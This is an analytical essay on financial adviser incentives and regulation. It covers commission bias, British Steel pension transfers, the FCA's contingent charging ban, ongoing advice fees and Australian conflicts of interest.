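It is suspicious that advisers' mistaken beliefs favour the products they are paid to sell. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, examined how advisers respond to different mistakes by clients. Trained auditors, each with an existing portfolio, posed as clients and met with advisers.

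Some of the portfolios were built by chasing past returns, a mistake that benefits an adviser who earns money from trades. Others went against the adviser's interests, either because they held a lot of company stock, which is risky for the client, or because they held very cheap index funds, which are usually a sensible choice. The advisers tended to support mistakes that earned them money and to argue against portfolios that did not. They encouraged return chasing, and they recommended active funds with higher fees even to clients whose portfolios were already cheap and well diversified.

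A self-interested adviser would behave like this, but so would an adviser who sincerely believed in active funds and past winners. Responses to the company stock do not distinguish the two, because an honest and well-informed adviser would also argue against it. The audit is therefore good evidence that advisers gave bad advice that was profitable for them, but weaker evidence that they knew it was bad. Sending auditors with the same portfolios to the same advisers before and after a commission ban would be more informative. Advisers who were acting out of self-interest should stop arguing against the index funds after the ban, while sincere believers should continue.

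There is better evidence that some advisers respond to incentives. *Beyond Performance* (Previtero and Xing, 2025) cites two studies of deferred annuities, which turn savings into income later in life. When advisers had a legal duty to act in clients' interests, they sold fewer expensive annuities, and clients' risk-adjusted returns improved. An adviser who already thought the expensive annuity was best would have had little reason to change. British platforms likewise stopped favouring high-commission funds once the commission ended.

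*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early version of the Canadian study, reported that advisers also sometimes made trades that served only themselves. It nevertheless attributed most of the differences in advisers' earnings to differences in belief.

### How much poor advice would remain

In the draft's most detailed model, clients of these two firms earned 3.22 percentage points a year less than passive investments. An adviser who held the same portfolio and collected the commission on it would have earned 2.26 points less. By this rough estimate, advisers' pay accounts for about one point of the clients' shortfall, and about 70% of the shortfall would have remained if the advisers had worked for nothing and recommended the same funds.

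That is what would happen if every adviser sincerely believed in their own advice. In practice, some would change their recommendations after a ban, which would shrink the shortfall further. But clients would probably pay for advice separately, as in Britain, so they might save much less than one point.

Returns also don't measure everything clients pay for. Using closely overlapping Canadian data, Previtero and Xing found that advisers' revenue depended on how many clients and accounts they had, and not significantly on investment performance. They suggest that clients value help with budgeting, tax and retirement planning, though they do not test whether the price is fair. This help could justify the point that went to the adviser, but it does little to justify the other 2.26 points, because a client could get the same planning from an adviser who recommended cheaper funds.

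### Retraining advisers or replacing them

If sincere belief is the problem, better training might help more than a change in pay. But a harder exam, like the one Britain introduced, will correct these beliefs only if it covers the evidence on costs and past returns and advisers accept that evidence. In the podcast interview, Linnainmaa described an experiment in which people learned to choose the cheapest credit card. They did much better immediately afterwards, but made the same mistakes again a few weeks later. Professionals who use the knowledge every day might remember more of it.

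Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest educating or screening advisers. But they warn that a licensing exam would require regulators to define good advice, and could make advice more expensive by keeping people out of the profession.

Which adviser a client has certainly makes a difference. In the Canadian data, clients' personal characteristics explained about 8% of the variation in the fees they paid, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 26%. Clients of the 10% of advisers with the worst personal returns earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the 10% with the best. Some of that gap must be luck, because advisers and clients held many of the same funds at the same time. The corresponding gap in fees, which does not depend on luck, was 0.26 percentage points between clients of the advisers with the cheapest and the most expensive portfolios.

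Clients did not generally move to the better advisers, and 98.9% of advisers with more than 100 clients stayed in business each year. At that rate, about 90% of them would still be advising ten years after a ban, unless the ban itself drove them out.

Some advisers also commit deliberate misconduct repeatedly. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American advisers had a misconduct record and that about a third of these were repeat offenders. Their data cover 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues estimated that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If 7% of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new misconduct. Removing all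 of them would leave about two thirds of it, even if their replacements committed none.

Employers remove far fewer than that. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those soon find another in financial services, so roughly 72 of every 100 offenders stay in the industry. The firms that hire the dismissed advisers tend to have worse records and pay less. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve clients who are unlikely to notice.

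Repeat offending does not prove that character matters more than pay, because an offender may have moved from one firm with bad incentives to another. A commission ban could reduce misconduct by advisers who are responding to those incentives, but it would do less about advisers who cheat under any pay scheme. A regulator would need to make it harder for that second group to be rehired.

Disciplinary records would not identify sincere advisers who prefer expensive investments, because they may never have broken a rule. Misconduct and sincere bad advice also seem to affect different clients. In the United States, misconduct is more common in counties with less educated and elderly populations, whereas Canadian clients with more financial knowledge paid slightly higher fees than those with less. A regulator looking for sincere but mistaken advisers could ask what they hold in their own accounts,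 although the answers would become less reliable once advisers knew why it was asking.

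## Pension transfer advice and the ban on payment by result

The 2013 ban still allowed contingent charging, in which the adviser is paid only if the client goes ahead with a transaction. The client pays this fee, so it is not commission, but an adviser who recommends against the transaction still earns nothing. The practice was most controversial in advice about giving up a guaranteed pension, and the FCA banned it for that advice in October 2020, nearly eight years after the ban on commission.

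### Giving up a guaranteed pension

A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life that is based on salary and years of service and usually rises with prices. If investments do badly or pensioners live longer than expected, the employer bears the cost. A defined contribution pension is a pot of savings, and the saver bears those risks.

Suppose a pension scheme owes someone £14,000 a year from age 65 and offers £350,000 in exchange. If the money only keeps pace with inflation after charges, it will provide the same income for 25 years. Someone who dies at 75 would leave £210,000 to their heirs, but someone who lives to 95 would have none of it left for the last five years, when the old pension would still have been paying. A transfer can therefore suit people who are seriously ill, or who are rich enough not to need the income and want to pass on the money. It is a poor exchange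 for most others, and the FCA tells advisers to assume that a transfer is unsuitable unless they can clearly show otherwise.

Demand for transfers grew after April 2015, when the government let people aged 55 and over draw on defined contribution savings as they liked. Members of defined benefit schemes could do the same only by transferring out, and the law required them to take advice first if their pension was worth more than £30,000. According to the FCA's *Pension transfer advice* (2020), nearly 235,000 people took this advice between April 2015 and September 2018, and more than 170,000 of them transferred.

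A typical contingent fee was 2% of the transfer value, or £7,000 on £350,000, and the client paid it out of the transferred money. An adviser who told the same client to stay earned nothing. Many firms charged for ordinary investment advice in the same way, and the FCA still found most of that advice suitable, so payment by result does not always lead to bad advice. It is more dangerous in pension transfers because the adviser can only recommend transferring or staying, and the fee depends on recommending a transfer, which is wrong for most people.

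Clients who transferred also paid for the advice given to those who stayed, but this explains only part of the fee. The FCA estimated that full advice should cost between £2,500 and £3,500, including a reasonable profit. If it costs £3,000 and seven clients in ten transfer, a firm needs about £4,300 from each client who transfers to cover the cost of advising all ten. Some of the remaining £2,700 of the fee may have paid for insurance, since advice to transfer is more likely than advice to stay to lead to a successful claim against the firm.

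### The British Steel transfers of 2017

The best-known failure of this market involved the British Steel Pension Scheme, which had about 130,000 members. Its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, was losing money. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), regulators agreed in August 2017 to let the company separate from the scheme. Members had until 22 December to choose between staying in the old scheme and joining a new one with smaller future pension increases. The old scheme was about to enter the Pension Protection Fund, a national safety net that typically pays somewhat reduced pensions. About 44,000 members who had not yet drawn their pensions could also transfer out if they sent in the paperwork by mid-February.

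An average of 166 members a year had transferred out over the previous ten years. This time 7,834 did, taking £2.8 billion with them. More members had become eligible in April 2017, when the scheme stopped building up new benefits, and transfer values had risen significantly, so some increase was likely whatever advisers did. But about 95% of those who left had taken advice from a regulated firm. The FCA estimates that 79% of the members who took advice transferred, and most of their advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred.

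One steelworker, whom the National Audit Office calls John, had a pension worth £600,000. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his fund had fallen by £80,000.

To find out how common such advice was, the FCA assessed 192 British Steel files from 28 firms and 377 files from across the transfer market.

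| Assessment of the advice | British Steel files | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 21% | 55% |
| Unclear, because information was missing | 32% | 28% |
| Unsuitable | 47% | 17% |

Missing information cannot explain the difference between the two samples. Even if all the unclear British Steel advice was suitable and all the unclear advice elsewhere was unsuitable, British Steel would still have the higher rate of unsuitable advice, at 47% compared with 45%.

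The 47% is less reliable as an estimate for all 7,834 transfers. About 369 firms advised British Steel members, and files from one firm tend to share that firm's faults. The FCA also generally aims its supervision at firms it considers risky. In an earlier set of British Steel files, covered in the FCA's *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice* (2018), 51% of the advice reviewed could be shown to be suitable, compared with 21% in the later sample.

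Contingent charging does not explain why British Steel advice was so much worse than the rest, because 60% of firms across the market used it between October 2018 and March 2020. The British Steel members faced tight deadlines and distrusted their employer, and many went to firms with little experience of handling many transfers. Of the 369 firms that advised them, 235 advised on fewer than ten British Steel transfers each. Some firms saved time with standardised advice, or gave too much weight to members' wish to leave. Advisers on a flat fee might have made the same mistakes in the rush, but they would still have been paid if they told a member to stay.

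In a 2017 survey, 263 of the 288 members who answered the question believed that their adviser had their best interests at heart. They resemble the naive clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's models. Their trust helps explain why, by early 2022, only a quarter of those advised to transfer had complained to the ombudsman or the industry's compensation scheme.

### Redress and the argument over the regulator

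Many of the firms that gave bad advice could not afford to compensate their clients. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays claims against failed firms, put the average British Steel loss at £82,600. Its payments are capped at £50,000 or £85,000, depending on when the firm failed. By March 2022 it had awarded £37.3 million against losses of £55.3 million, leaving members £18 million short.

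The FCA at first relied on members to complain, then set up a compulsory redress scheme. It reports having secured a total of about £106 million for 1,870 former members (FCA, 2026). It now considers 46% of the advice unsuitable, which would be about 3,400 of the members who took advice and left. Some of the 3,400 who are not among the 1,870 may have received compensation by another route or had no loss to claim, since the calculated loss changes with financial markets.

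The Complaints Commissioner, who investigates complaints about Britain's financial regulators, concluded in the *Summary of the Final Report* that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". The FCA had known before the British Steel transfers that the market was risky. Its own reviews had identified conflicts of interest from contingent charging, gaps in advisers' expertise and repeated breaches of the rules. The Commissioner found no undue delay in the enforcement cases the FCA did bring, but thought earlier action could have reduced the harm.

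In its reply of 26 March 2026, the FCA rejected the main finding. It argued that it could not have banned contingent charging immediately, because major rule changes require consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and that a sudden ban might have left vulnerable people without advice. It added that transfers had been presumed unsuitable under its rules since 2007, and that 54% of the British Steel advice was suitable.

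Procedure explains only part of the delay. A parliamentary committee called for a ban in February 2018, but the FCA did not formally propose one until July 2019. The presumption against transfers is also a weak defence, because the FCA proposed removing it in June 2017, when the British Steel restructuring was already under way. It dropped that plan the following March. The 54% figure covers all advice that the FCA did not judge unsuitable. In the file review that the National Audit Office described, about a third of the advice was neither clearly suitable nor clearly unsuitable.

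### Was contingent charging to blame?

The FCA also hesitated because it was unsure that a ban would address the cause of poor outcomes. In October 2018, it said that the evidence it had seen did not show contingent charging to be the main cause. Opponents of a ban had pointed to bad advice that advisers gave without contingent fees, for example in some exercises where employers offered members better terms to leave the scheme.

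By 2020 the FCA had decided on a ban, but it could not prove from its file reviews that contingent charging led to unsuitable advice. Contingent charging was so common that there were too few other cases for a robust comparison. Advisers could also earn yearly fees on the transferred money, so either payment might have led to an unsuitable recommendation. The FCA also said, in response to a freedom of information request, that its reviewers had used their own judgement to classify how each client was charged, and that it had not verified their classifications.

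The pensions consultancy LCP obtained figures through another freedom of information request. *Over 65% of contingent charging DB clients transferred pension* (Angeloni, 2021) reports that the average transfer rate was 68% at firms that used only contingent charging and 28% at firms that never used it. The figures covered 1,014 firms and, according to Investment International, left out 335 with mixed charges. LCP called this the strongest evidence yet of potential bias, though MoneyAge's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* reports that LCP conceded other factors might be at work.

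One such factor is selection, meaning that the two kinds of firm may have advised different people. A firm that earns nothing when a client stays has good reason to turn away unpromising clients before it starts work. Imagine two firms that each hear from 100 people, 28 of whom will end up transferring:

- The firm with a flat fee advises all 100, so its transfer rate is 28%.
- The firm with a contingent fee has a short conversation with each person, sends 59 of them away and advises the other 41. The same 28 people transfer, and its rate is 68%.

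In this example, the method of charging produces the whole gap without changing any decision to transfer. Real firms did screen people this way, and some advisers told the FCA that its data understated how many dropped out at that stage.

Advisers' beliefs could also affect how they charge. Those who think that most people are better off with a pot of money may choose contingent charging because they expect most clients to transfer, while more cautious advisers would need a fee for advising against a transfer. As with the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves, changing how advisers who favour transfers are paid would not change what they believe.

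Clients' own preferences could have raised or lowered contingent firms' transfer rates. People without savings could often afford advice only if the fee came out of their pension, so those determined to transfer may have gone to these firms. But contingent advice was also free for anyone who didn't transfer, which should have attracted people who were merely curious and lowered the firms' transfer rates.

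Pay probably explains part of the gap of 40 percentage points, given how readily advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment responded to a small bonus. But comparing different firms cannot show how large that part is. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they changed how they charged.

### The ban of October 2020

The new rules required advisers to charge a client the same amount in pounds whether they recommended transferring or staying. The FCA went ahead without proof that contingent charging caused bad advice, because it considered the conflict of interest obvious and thought little harm would result if it was wrong. It expected some people to give up on advice once they had to pay for it, and estimated that two thirds of them would not have been suited to a transfer. The other third might have gained from transferring, but would still have a guaranteed pension.

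Much of the detail was meant to stop firms from recovering the old fee through other charges. The single charge had to cover advice on where to invest the money and arranging the transfer, even if a second firm did part of the work. A firm could not charge a token amount for the transfer advice, or charge more for looking after transferred money than other investments. Contingent charging remained legal only for clients who could not otherwise pay and who were seriously ill or in serious financial difficulty.

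The FCA also introduced abridged advice, a shorter and cheaper service. The adviser can recommend staying or say that the answer is unclear without full advice, but cannot recommend a transfer. As in 2013, other rules took effect on the same date. They required clearer information about charges, checks that clients understood the risks, and 15 hours of specialist training a year.

Firms largely complied. In the FCA's own evaluation, *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) found that just under 70% of the firms that had used contingent charging and were still advising had stopped it completely within six months. Six months later, over 90% had. About 5% of clients qualified for the exceptions at first, and later only about 1%. Clients who insisted on transferring against advice could have been another loophole, but they made up just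 over 12% of those advised to stay, slightly below the 13% the FCA had assumed. The ban therefore did change how advisers were paid, unlike in India, where brokers kept much of their commission through other fees.

### Fewer people advised

The number of transfers fell by 88% in four years. The FCA's figures run from April to March, so 2020–21 includes six months before the ban and six months after it.

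| Year | People advised | Transfers | Share who transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55% |
| 2020–21 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62% |
| 2021–22 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58% |
| 2023–24 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43% |

There were 28,471 fewer transfers in 2023–24 than in 2019–20. If 55% of the 9,239 people advised in 2023–24 had transferred, as in 2019–20, there would have been about 5,086 transfers. The drop in the number of people advised therefore accounts for about 27,366 of the decrease, or 96%. The fall in the share who transferred accounts for the other 1,105.

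The split depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the 2023–24 share to the 58,956 people advised in 2019–20 gives 25,404 transfers. On that basis, the lower share accounts for 25% of the fall and the smaller number of people for 75%. In either order, most of the decline came from fewer people taking advice rather than from advisers telling more of their clients to stay.

The timing also suggests that pay does not explain the whole gap between 68% and 28%. The share of clients who transferred rose after firms lost the contingent fee, was still above its starting point in 2022–23, and fell below it only in 2023–24, more than two years after the ban. If pay had caused the whole gap, the share should have dropped sharply once the fee was banned.

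This could be persistent bias, with advisers still recommending transfers that no longer earned them a larger initial fee. It could equally reflect a change in clients. People who must pay thousands of pounds for advice, whatever it recommends, may not seek it unless they already expect to transfer, and firms may discourage those who are unlikely to. The FCA had predicted that the share of clients who transferred might rise for this reason. Advisers could therefore have become more careful with each client even as that share rose.

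The change in fees supports the idea that the ban deterred people from seeking advice. The FCA had expected clients who transferred to pay £2,500 to £3,500 less. Instead, the average fee for clients advised to transfer rose from about £6,900 just before the ban to £7,100 two years later, a fall only after adjusting for inflation. Clients advised to stay had often paid nothing before the ban, but by late 2021 they were paying about £4,000 for full advice. Inderst and Ottaviani's model of agents who must find their own clients predicts a similar fall in the number of people advised.

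### Other reasons for the decline

The number of firms giving transfer advice also fell. This is the only change for which the FCA tried to isolate the ban's effect. It used difference-in-differences, which compares a group that a rule affects with one that it does not. The technical annex, the FCA's *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (2025), compares firms that had charged at least one client contingently in the two years before the ban with firms that had not.

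| Firms giving transfer advice | October 2019 to March 2020 | October 2020 to March 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used contingent charging | 680 | 430 | −250 (−37%) |
| Had not used it | 280 | 159 | −121 (−43%) |

The method assumes that without the ban both groups would have lost the same number of firms. The contingent group lost 250 and the other group lost 121, so the FCA attributes the difference of 129 to the ban. In a regression covering the period up to September 2022, the estimated effect is 195 firms.

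This assumption is hard to accept, because the contingent group was more than twice as large. If insurance costs or the pandemic drove out 43% of the firms that the ban did not affect, one might expect them to drive out 43% of the contingent firms too, which would be 294 firms. Only 250 of those firms actually left. If the same rate applied to both groups, there is no sign that the ban drove firms away, and it might even seem to have kept 44 of them in business.

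The FCA's other tests are inconclusive. Two models using data on individual firms suggest that the ban made a firm about 3 or 6 percentage points less likely to give transfer advice, but the smaller estimate could be due to chance. The FCA also found that the contingent group had started shrinking faster before the rules took effect, in the six months that included the ban's announcement in June 2020. It concludes that firms left in anticipation, which fits what its supervisors heard. When it tested a start date another six months earlier, it still found an extra fall of 91 firms, but that estimate is too imprecise to show whether the groups were already diverging.

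Rising insurance premiums were pushing firms out of transfer advice. The median premium for professional indemnity cover, which pays claims for bad advice, rose from £20,437 in the six months to March 2019 to £35,000 in the six months before the ban, and reached £50,438 by September 2022. Insurers were reacting partly to the FCA's findings about unsuitable advice. Supervision also had a separate effect. About 70% of the high-risk firms that the FCA identified in 2018 had stopped giving transfer advice by the end of that year.

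Abridged advice changed who went on to take full advice. By September 2022, 63% of the firms in the market were providing it. The average charge for a recommendation to stay in the pension scheme was between £600 and £900, and many clients paid nothing. Some people who would once have taken full advice and stayed were now told to stay at the abridged stage, which would raise the share of transfers among those who did take full advice. But most people who took abridged advice were told it was unclear whether they should transfer, and Bridger and colleagues could not trace what they did next.

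Rising interest rates are probably the main reason for the collapse after 2022. A transfer value is the sum a scheme would need today to pay the pension later, and higher interest rates make that sum smaller. A payment of £10,000 due in 20 years is worth about £8,200 now at an interest rate of 1% a year, but only about £4,600 at 4%. The government bond yields that schemes use in this calculation began to rise at the end of 2021. Members then saw much smaller offers for the same pension, so fewer had reason to ask for advice or to accept. Bridger and colleagues ended their main analysis in September 2022 for this reason, so the years with the largest falls in the table are the weakest evidence of the ban's effect.

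### Suitability

Nobody measured whether the quality of transfer advice improved after the ban. When the FCA introduced the ban, it assumed that almost 70% of transfer advice was suitable and hoped to bring the rate closer to the 95% or so that it estimated for other investment advice. Its evaluation did not test whether the rate had risen, because collecting and assessing advice files would have been expensive for firms and for the regulator. Supervisors' findings suggest that unsuitable advice has become less common, but the findings come from small samples of firms chosen for seeming risky.

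A survey in May 2024 found a net satisfaction rate of 68% among 218 people who had transferred in the previous four years. Like the steelworkers who trusted their advisers, they may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and some will find out only if they outlive their savings. The FCA had 377 files from across the market before the ban. Assessing a similar sample from 2021 or 2022 by the same standard would have shown whether advice had improved, but not how much of any improvement was due to the change in pay.

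## Ongoing fees and in-house products after the bans

Contingent fees replaced only part of the commission income that British advisers lost. Most of their income now comes from the ongoing advice charge, a yearly fee for continuing advice that is usually a percentage of the client's investments. In its 2020 evaluation, the Financial Conduct Authority found that firms offering both one-off and ongoing advice placed more than 90% of new clients in the ongoing service. Ongoing advice grew from 60% of revenue in 2016 to 70% in 2019.

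Britain and Australia have both had scandals over firms charging yearly fees for advice they never gave. Such charges would be displacement if firms adopted them in response to the bans, but neither scandal is a clear case of this.

### What a yearly charge costs

On average, British firms charged 2.4% of the investment for initial advice and 0.8% a year afterwards. A client with £150,000, close to the average, would pay £3,600 at the start and £1,200 a year after that. Over ten years, the yearly charges would total £12,000 if the portfolio stayed the same size.

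An ongoing fee costs more if the portfolio grows, because the fee grows too and the client loses the returns on the money paid in fees. The table is based on assumed investment growth of 5% a year before the adviser's charge, and leaves out the initial fee.

| Yearly advice charge | Value of £150,000 after ten years | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| None | £244,300 | – |
| 0.5% | £232,400 | £11,900 |
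| 0.8% | £225,500 | £18,900 |
| 1.0% | £221,000 | £23,400 |

At 0.8%, about £15,200 of the cost is fees and the rest is lost growth. Clients also pay for the investments themselves, at an average of 1.1% a year and a range of 0.4% to 2.0%. The FCA found no evidence that firms with high advice charges offset them by choosing cheaper portfolios.

More than 80% of ongoing services charged one of three round percentages. Services that charged 1% did not have noticeably different features from those that charged 0.5%, although the difference would cost the client in the table about £11,400. Firms with more clients or richer ones did not generally charge lower rates. These figures come from the FCA's survey of firms, which was voluntary and covered about a quarter of all clients. The survey recorded what each service included but not how well advisers did the work, and some may do the same job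 much better than others.

Most firms said that clients chose the ongoing service. The FCA suspected that it was often the default, and that some clients were paying for a service they did not need. Its interviews with consumers support this suspicion, since people generally wanted help with one decision at a time. However, they did want continuing help with managing an investment portfolio, and many clients of advisers have one.

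The growing share of revenue from ongoing charges looks like further evidence that firms were pushing these services, but it could have happened without any change in their behaviour. Imagine a firm that opens in January 2013 and takes on the same number of clients every year. Their portfolios are all the same size and never grow, and nobody leaves. Each client pays 2.4% on joining and 0.8% every year, including the first. In year *n*, the ongoing share of the firm's revenue is

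0.8*n* / (2.4 + 0.8*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 3).

That gives 57% in 2016, 70% in 2019 and 80% in 2024. The actual shares of advice-charge revenue were 60%, 70% and, by early 2025, about 80%. The close match is partly luck, because real firms lose clients and already had many in 2013. But a firm that keeps its clients will earn a growing share of its income from yearly fees even if it treats new clients as before.

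### What the fee rewards

An adviser who charges 0.8% a year on every investment has a reason to gather investments and keep them, but no reason to prefer the bond that used to pay 6% commission. Suppose the client with £150,000 asks whether to use £50,000 of it to pay off part of a mortgage. If the adviser says yes and the client does so, the yearly fee falls from £1,200 to £800. The fee would also fall if the client gave money to their children or bought a guaranteed income for life.

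The conflict is larger in pension transfers. An adviser who charges 0.8% a year earns nothing from a £350,000 pension while it stays in the employer's scheme, but £2,800 a year once the client has transferred it. The 2020 ban on contingent charging left this yearly income in place.

The fee also gives advisers little incentive to do the work it is supposed to pay for. One firm told the FCA that technology could cut the time needed to prepare a yearly review from six hours to 45 minutes. A fee of £1,200 works out at £200 an hour for the longer review and £1,600 an hour for the shorter one. An adviser who skips the review still gets the £1,200, at least until the client notices, and most firms expected clients to stay for over ten years. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an adviser paid this way would put effort into finding clients and keeping them happy, and would do careful reviews only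 if doing so helped with that or the adviser enjoyed it.

Trail commission had the same weakness, so the ban did not create it. The rules on the new charge are stricter. The main rule allows a firm to take an ongoing charge only if it has told the client what continuing service the charge pays for, and the client can cancel without penalty and without giving a reason. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, quotes this rule in one of its decisions. Products that the client pays into regularly are exempt, provided the firm says that no further advice will follow. A client who hears nothing from the adviser for years may now be able to claim the money back, whereas under trail commission that client had little to complain about.

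### Refunds at St. James's Place

Many clients of St. James's Place, one of Britain's largest advice firms, tried to do so. The company set aside £426 million before tax for possible refunds of ongoing fees, according to its 2023 results, *Robust underlying financial performance impacted by one-off provision* (2024). The Independent's *Wealth managers St James's Place sets aside £426m for client refunds* reports that the provision turned a pre-tax profit of £503.9 million in 2022 into a loss of £4.5 million. The shares fell by more than 30% on the morning of the announcement, according to Coumbe's *St James's Place results lay bare cost and charging challenges* (2024).

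After complaints rose sharply in late 2023, the company decided to check its records back to 2018. Its evidence was less complete for the years before 2021, when it began using a new record-keeping system. The £426 million is therefore a poor measure of how much advice the company failed to give. If an adviser properly reviewed a client's portfolio in 2019 but left no record, the company might still have to refund the fee.

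The company had already decided in 2023 to overhaul its charges. The new structure, introduced in 2025, lists the charge for advice separately from those for the product and the funds, and drops exit charges on most new bonds and pensions. Both changes make the right to cancel more useful. Clients who see a separate charge for advice are more likely to ask what they get for it, and those who face no exit charge can more easily leave if the answer disappoints them.

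### Most clients got their reviews

To check whether the problem was widespread, the FCA asked 22 of the largest advice firms in February 2024 for seven years of data on the suitability reviews they had promised, in which an adviser checks that a client's investments still fit their needs. The FCA published the results in *Ongoing financial advice services* (2025).

| What happened to the promised review | Share of cases |
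|---|---|
| The firm carried it out | About 83% |
| The client declined it or did not respond | About 15% |
| The firm made no attempt | Under 2% |

The FCA said it did not currently consider the problem systemic. Firms failed to attempt 2% of reviews, and that share would have been far higher if yearly fees had led advisers in general to stop working for existing clients. This is the best evidence against the view that, in Britain, charging clients for services they did not receive replaced commission bias.

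The firms supplied the figures themselves, and a few could not readily produce data for every year. The firms were not a representative sample, and their results differed. A firm with poor records might also be tempted to count clients it never contacted as clients who did not respond.

About 4 million clients pay for ongoing advice. If each were due one review a year, a failure rate of 2% would mean that firms never attempted 80,000 reviews a year. More clients declined a review or did not respond, and many of them presumably went on paying. A client who pays £1,200 a year and ignores five yearly invitations has spent £6,000 on reviews that never took place. The FCA considered refunds less likely in such cases, but said firms should ask whether the service was still in the client's interest. Some firms already had a policy of stopping the fee when a client had not engaged for a while.

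The FCA counted reviews but did not assess their quality. An adviser who wants to keep £150,000 under management has good reason to hold a review each year, and may still advise against paying off the mortgage each time. The figures are therefore much better evidence of whether firms charged for reviews they didn't hold than of whether the percentage fee biased their advice.

### New rules from 2027

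In March 2026 Britain's FCA proposed relaxing the requirement that made those missed reviews easy to count, partly to keep an earlier promise to revisit ongoing advice (*CP26/10*, 2026). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK regulator moves to streamline investment and pensions advice regime* (2026), the proposal would replace the compulsory annual review with periodic reviews at intervals each firm would set to suit its clients. The FCA thought this could reduce costs for some clients and free advisers to see more people, according to another law firm, Proskauer.

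The FCA published the final rules in *PS26/27* (2026) on 2 December 2026, and most take effect on 2 June 2027. Firms will decide for themselves how often to review a client's investments, taking account of the client's needs, characteristics and objectives. If a client complains, the ombudsman will consider how the firm has shown that it weighed these factors, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*.

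A retired client whose circumstances never change may not need a full review every year, and a cheaper service with fewer reviews could suit them well. But they benefit only if the fee actually falls. A client who pays £1,200 a year and has a review every third year is paying £3,600 per review. Since British firms face little competition on price, some may reduce the service and keep the fee the same. A regulator will also find it harder to catch these firms, because counting missed yearly reviews is easier than judging whether a three-year interval was reasonable.

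The same rules make it easier to sell advice on a single decision, such as how to invest some savings, without a full review of the client's finances. Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026) reports the regulator's estimate that more than 200,000 people could gain access to this kind of advice or to ongoing services at different levels. Most people in the 2020 interviews said they wanted one-off advice, which has no yearly fee. The estimate may be optimistic, because firms had tried something similar before and found too little demand.

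Advisers also still receive trail commission on investments from before 2013. The 2026 consultation asked for views on this commission but proposed no change to it. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that a separate change to the rules on commission rebates by platforms took effect on the day the final rules came out.

### Australia: fees for no service

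Australia's 2013 reform tried from the start to deal with fees that clients had forgotten they were paying. Besides banning most commission on new business, it required advisers to send clients a yearly statement of their fees. Advisers also had to get new clients' agreement every two years to go on charging them, or lose the income.

Large institutions nevertheless charged many customers for ongoing advice that they never provided. ASIC, the Australian regulator, reported on these failures in October 2016. They then became a central subject of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in banking and finance. The former judge Kenneth Hayne led the inquiry, which published its final report in February 2019.

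Much of the charging for no service began before the 2013 ban, so firms cannot have started it to replace lost commission. In one case that the inquiry heard, an adviser in the Commonwealth Bank's group charged a client for more than a decade after the client's death in 2004.

Firms still earned ongoing fees after the reform, so the charging that continued is not a case of bias outlasting its incentive. The rule that clients must agree to the fees every two years did not cover existing clients, so a fee that began in 2008 could continue until someone noticed it. The reform therefore left the incentive almost unchanged for existing clients, who were the most exposed to it.

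Displacement might still explain some of the charges that firms introduced after 2013, or shortly before in anticipation of the ban. Testing this would require a yearly count of new fee agreements that went unserved, to see whether the number rose as commission disappeared. The total refunded over the whole period does not show whether it did.

### Australian banks and their own products

The 2013 reform also allowed institutions to keep selling their own products through their own advisers. To address this conflict, the law required advisers to act in the client's best interests and to put those interests ahead of the firm's. In *Vertically integrated institutions and conflicts of interest* (2018), the regulator ASIC examined how well this worked at the four biggest banks and AMP, a large financial group.

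ASIC first looked at the lists of products that the institutions' advisers could recommend. In-house products made up 21% of the lists but received 68% of the money clients invested on advice. They received 91% of the money invested in platforms, but only 53% of the money in the category ASIC called investments. More than half of the advice firms directed over 60% of clients' money in-house, while three directed less than half.

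The law firm Allens (2018) questioned what can safely be inferred from comparing the lists with the sales. Its doubt was reasonable, because the number of products on a list is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a list has one in-house platform and four outside ones, and the in-house platform is the best choice for half of all clients. Good advisers would then put half their clients into the in-house platform, which makes up a fifth of the list. If the firm added five more outside platforms that nobody needed, the in-house share of the list would fall to a tenth and the mismatch would look twice as bad, even though no client's advice had changed. ASIC itself said it did not expect the two percentages to match.

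Customers can also have good reasons to prefer a large institution's products. They may find it convenient to deal with one company, or trust it to pay if something goes wrong. By mid-2017, 39 Australian financial firms had failed to pay A$14.1 million that the ombudsman had awarded to 218 consumers. About half of these firms were financial planners and advisers, and the unpaid awards were concentrated among small and medium-sized firms.

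ASIC's second test was more informative because ASIC read client files. In each file, an adviser had recommended an in-house platform for retirement savings to a new customer. In 75% of the files, the adviser had not shown that the advice met the best-interests duty and related obligations. In 10%, the advice was likely to leave the customer significantly worse off, typically because the new platform had much higher fees or worse insurance, with no benefits to make up for it.

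According to Wootton (2018), in *ASIC report shows quality concerns still valid*, 19 of the 200 files sampled fell into that last group. Wootton describes another 130 as falling short of the regulator's standard for record-keeping. The common faults in these files were more serious than missing paperwork. Advisers had not shown that they had properly researched the customer's existing products or based their judgements on the customer's circumstances. Someone who replaces a pension without looking closely at the old one may still get a good result by luck, and ASIC accepted that these customers had not necessarily lost out.

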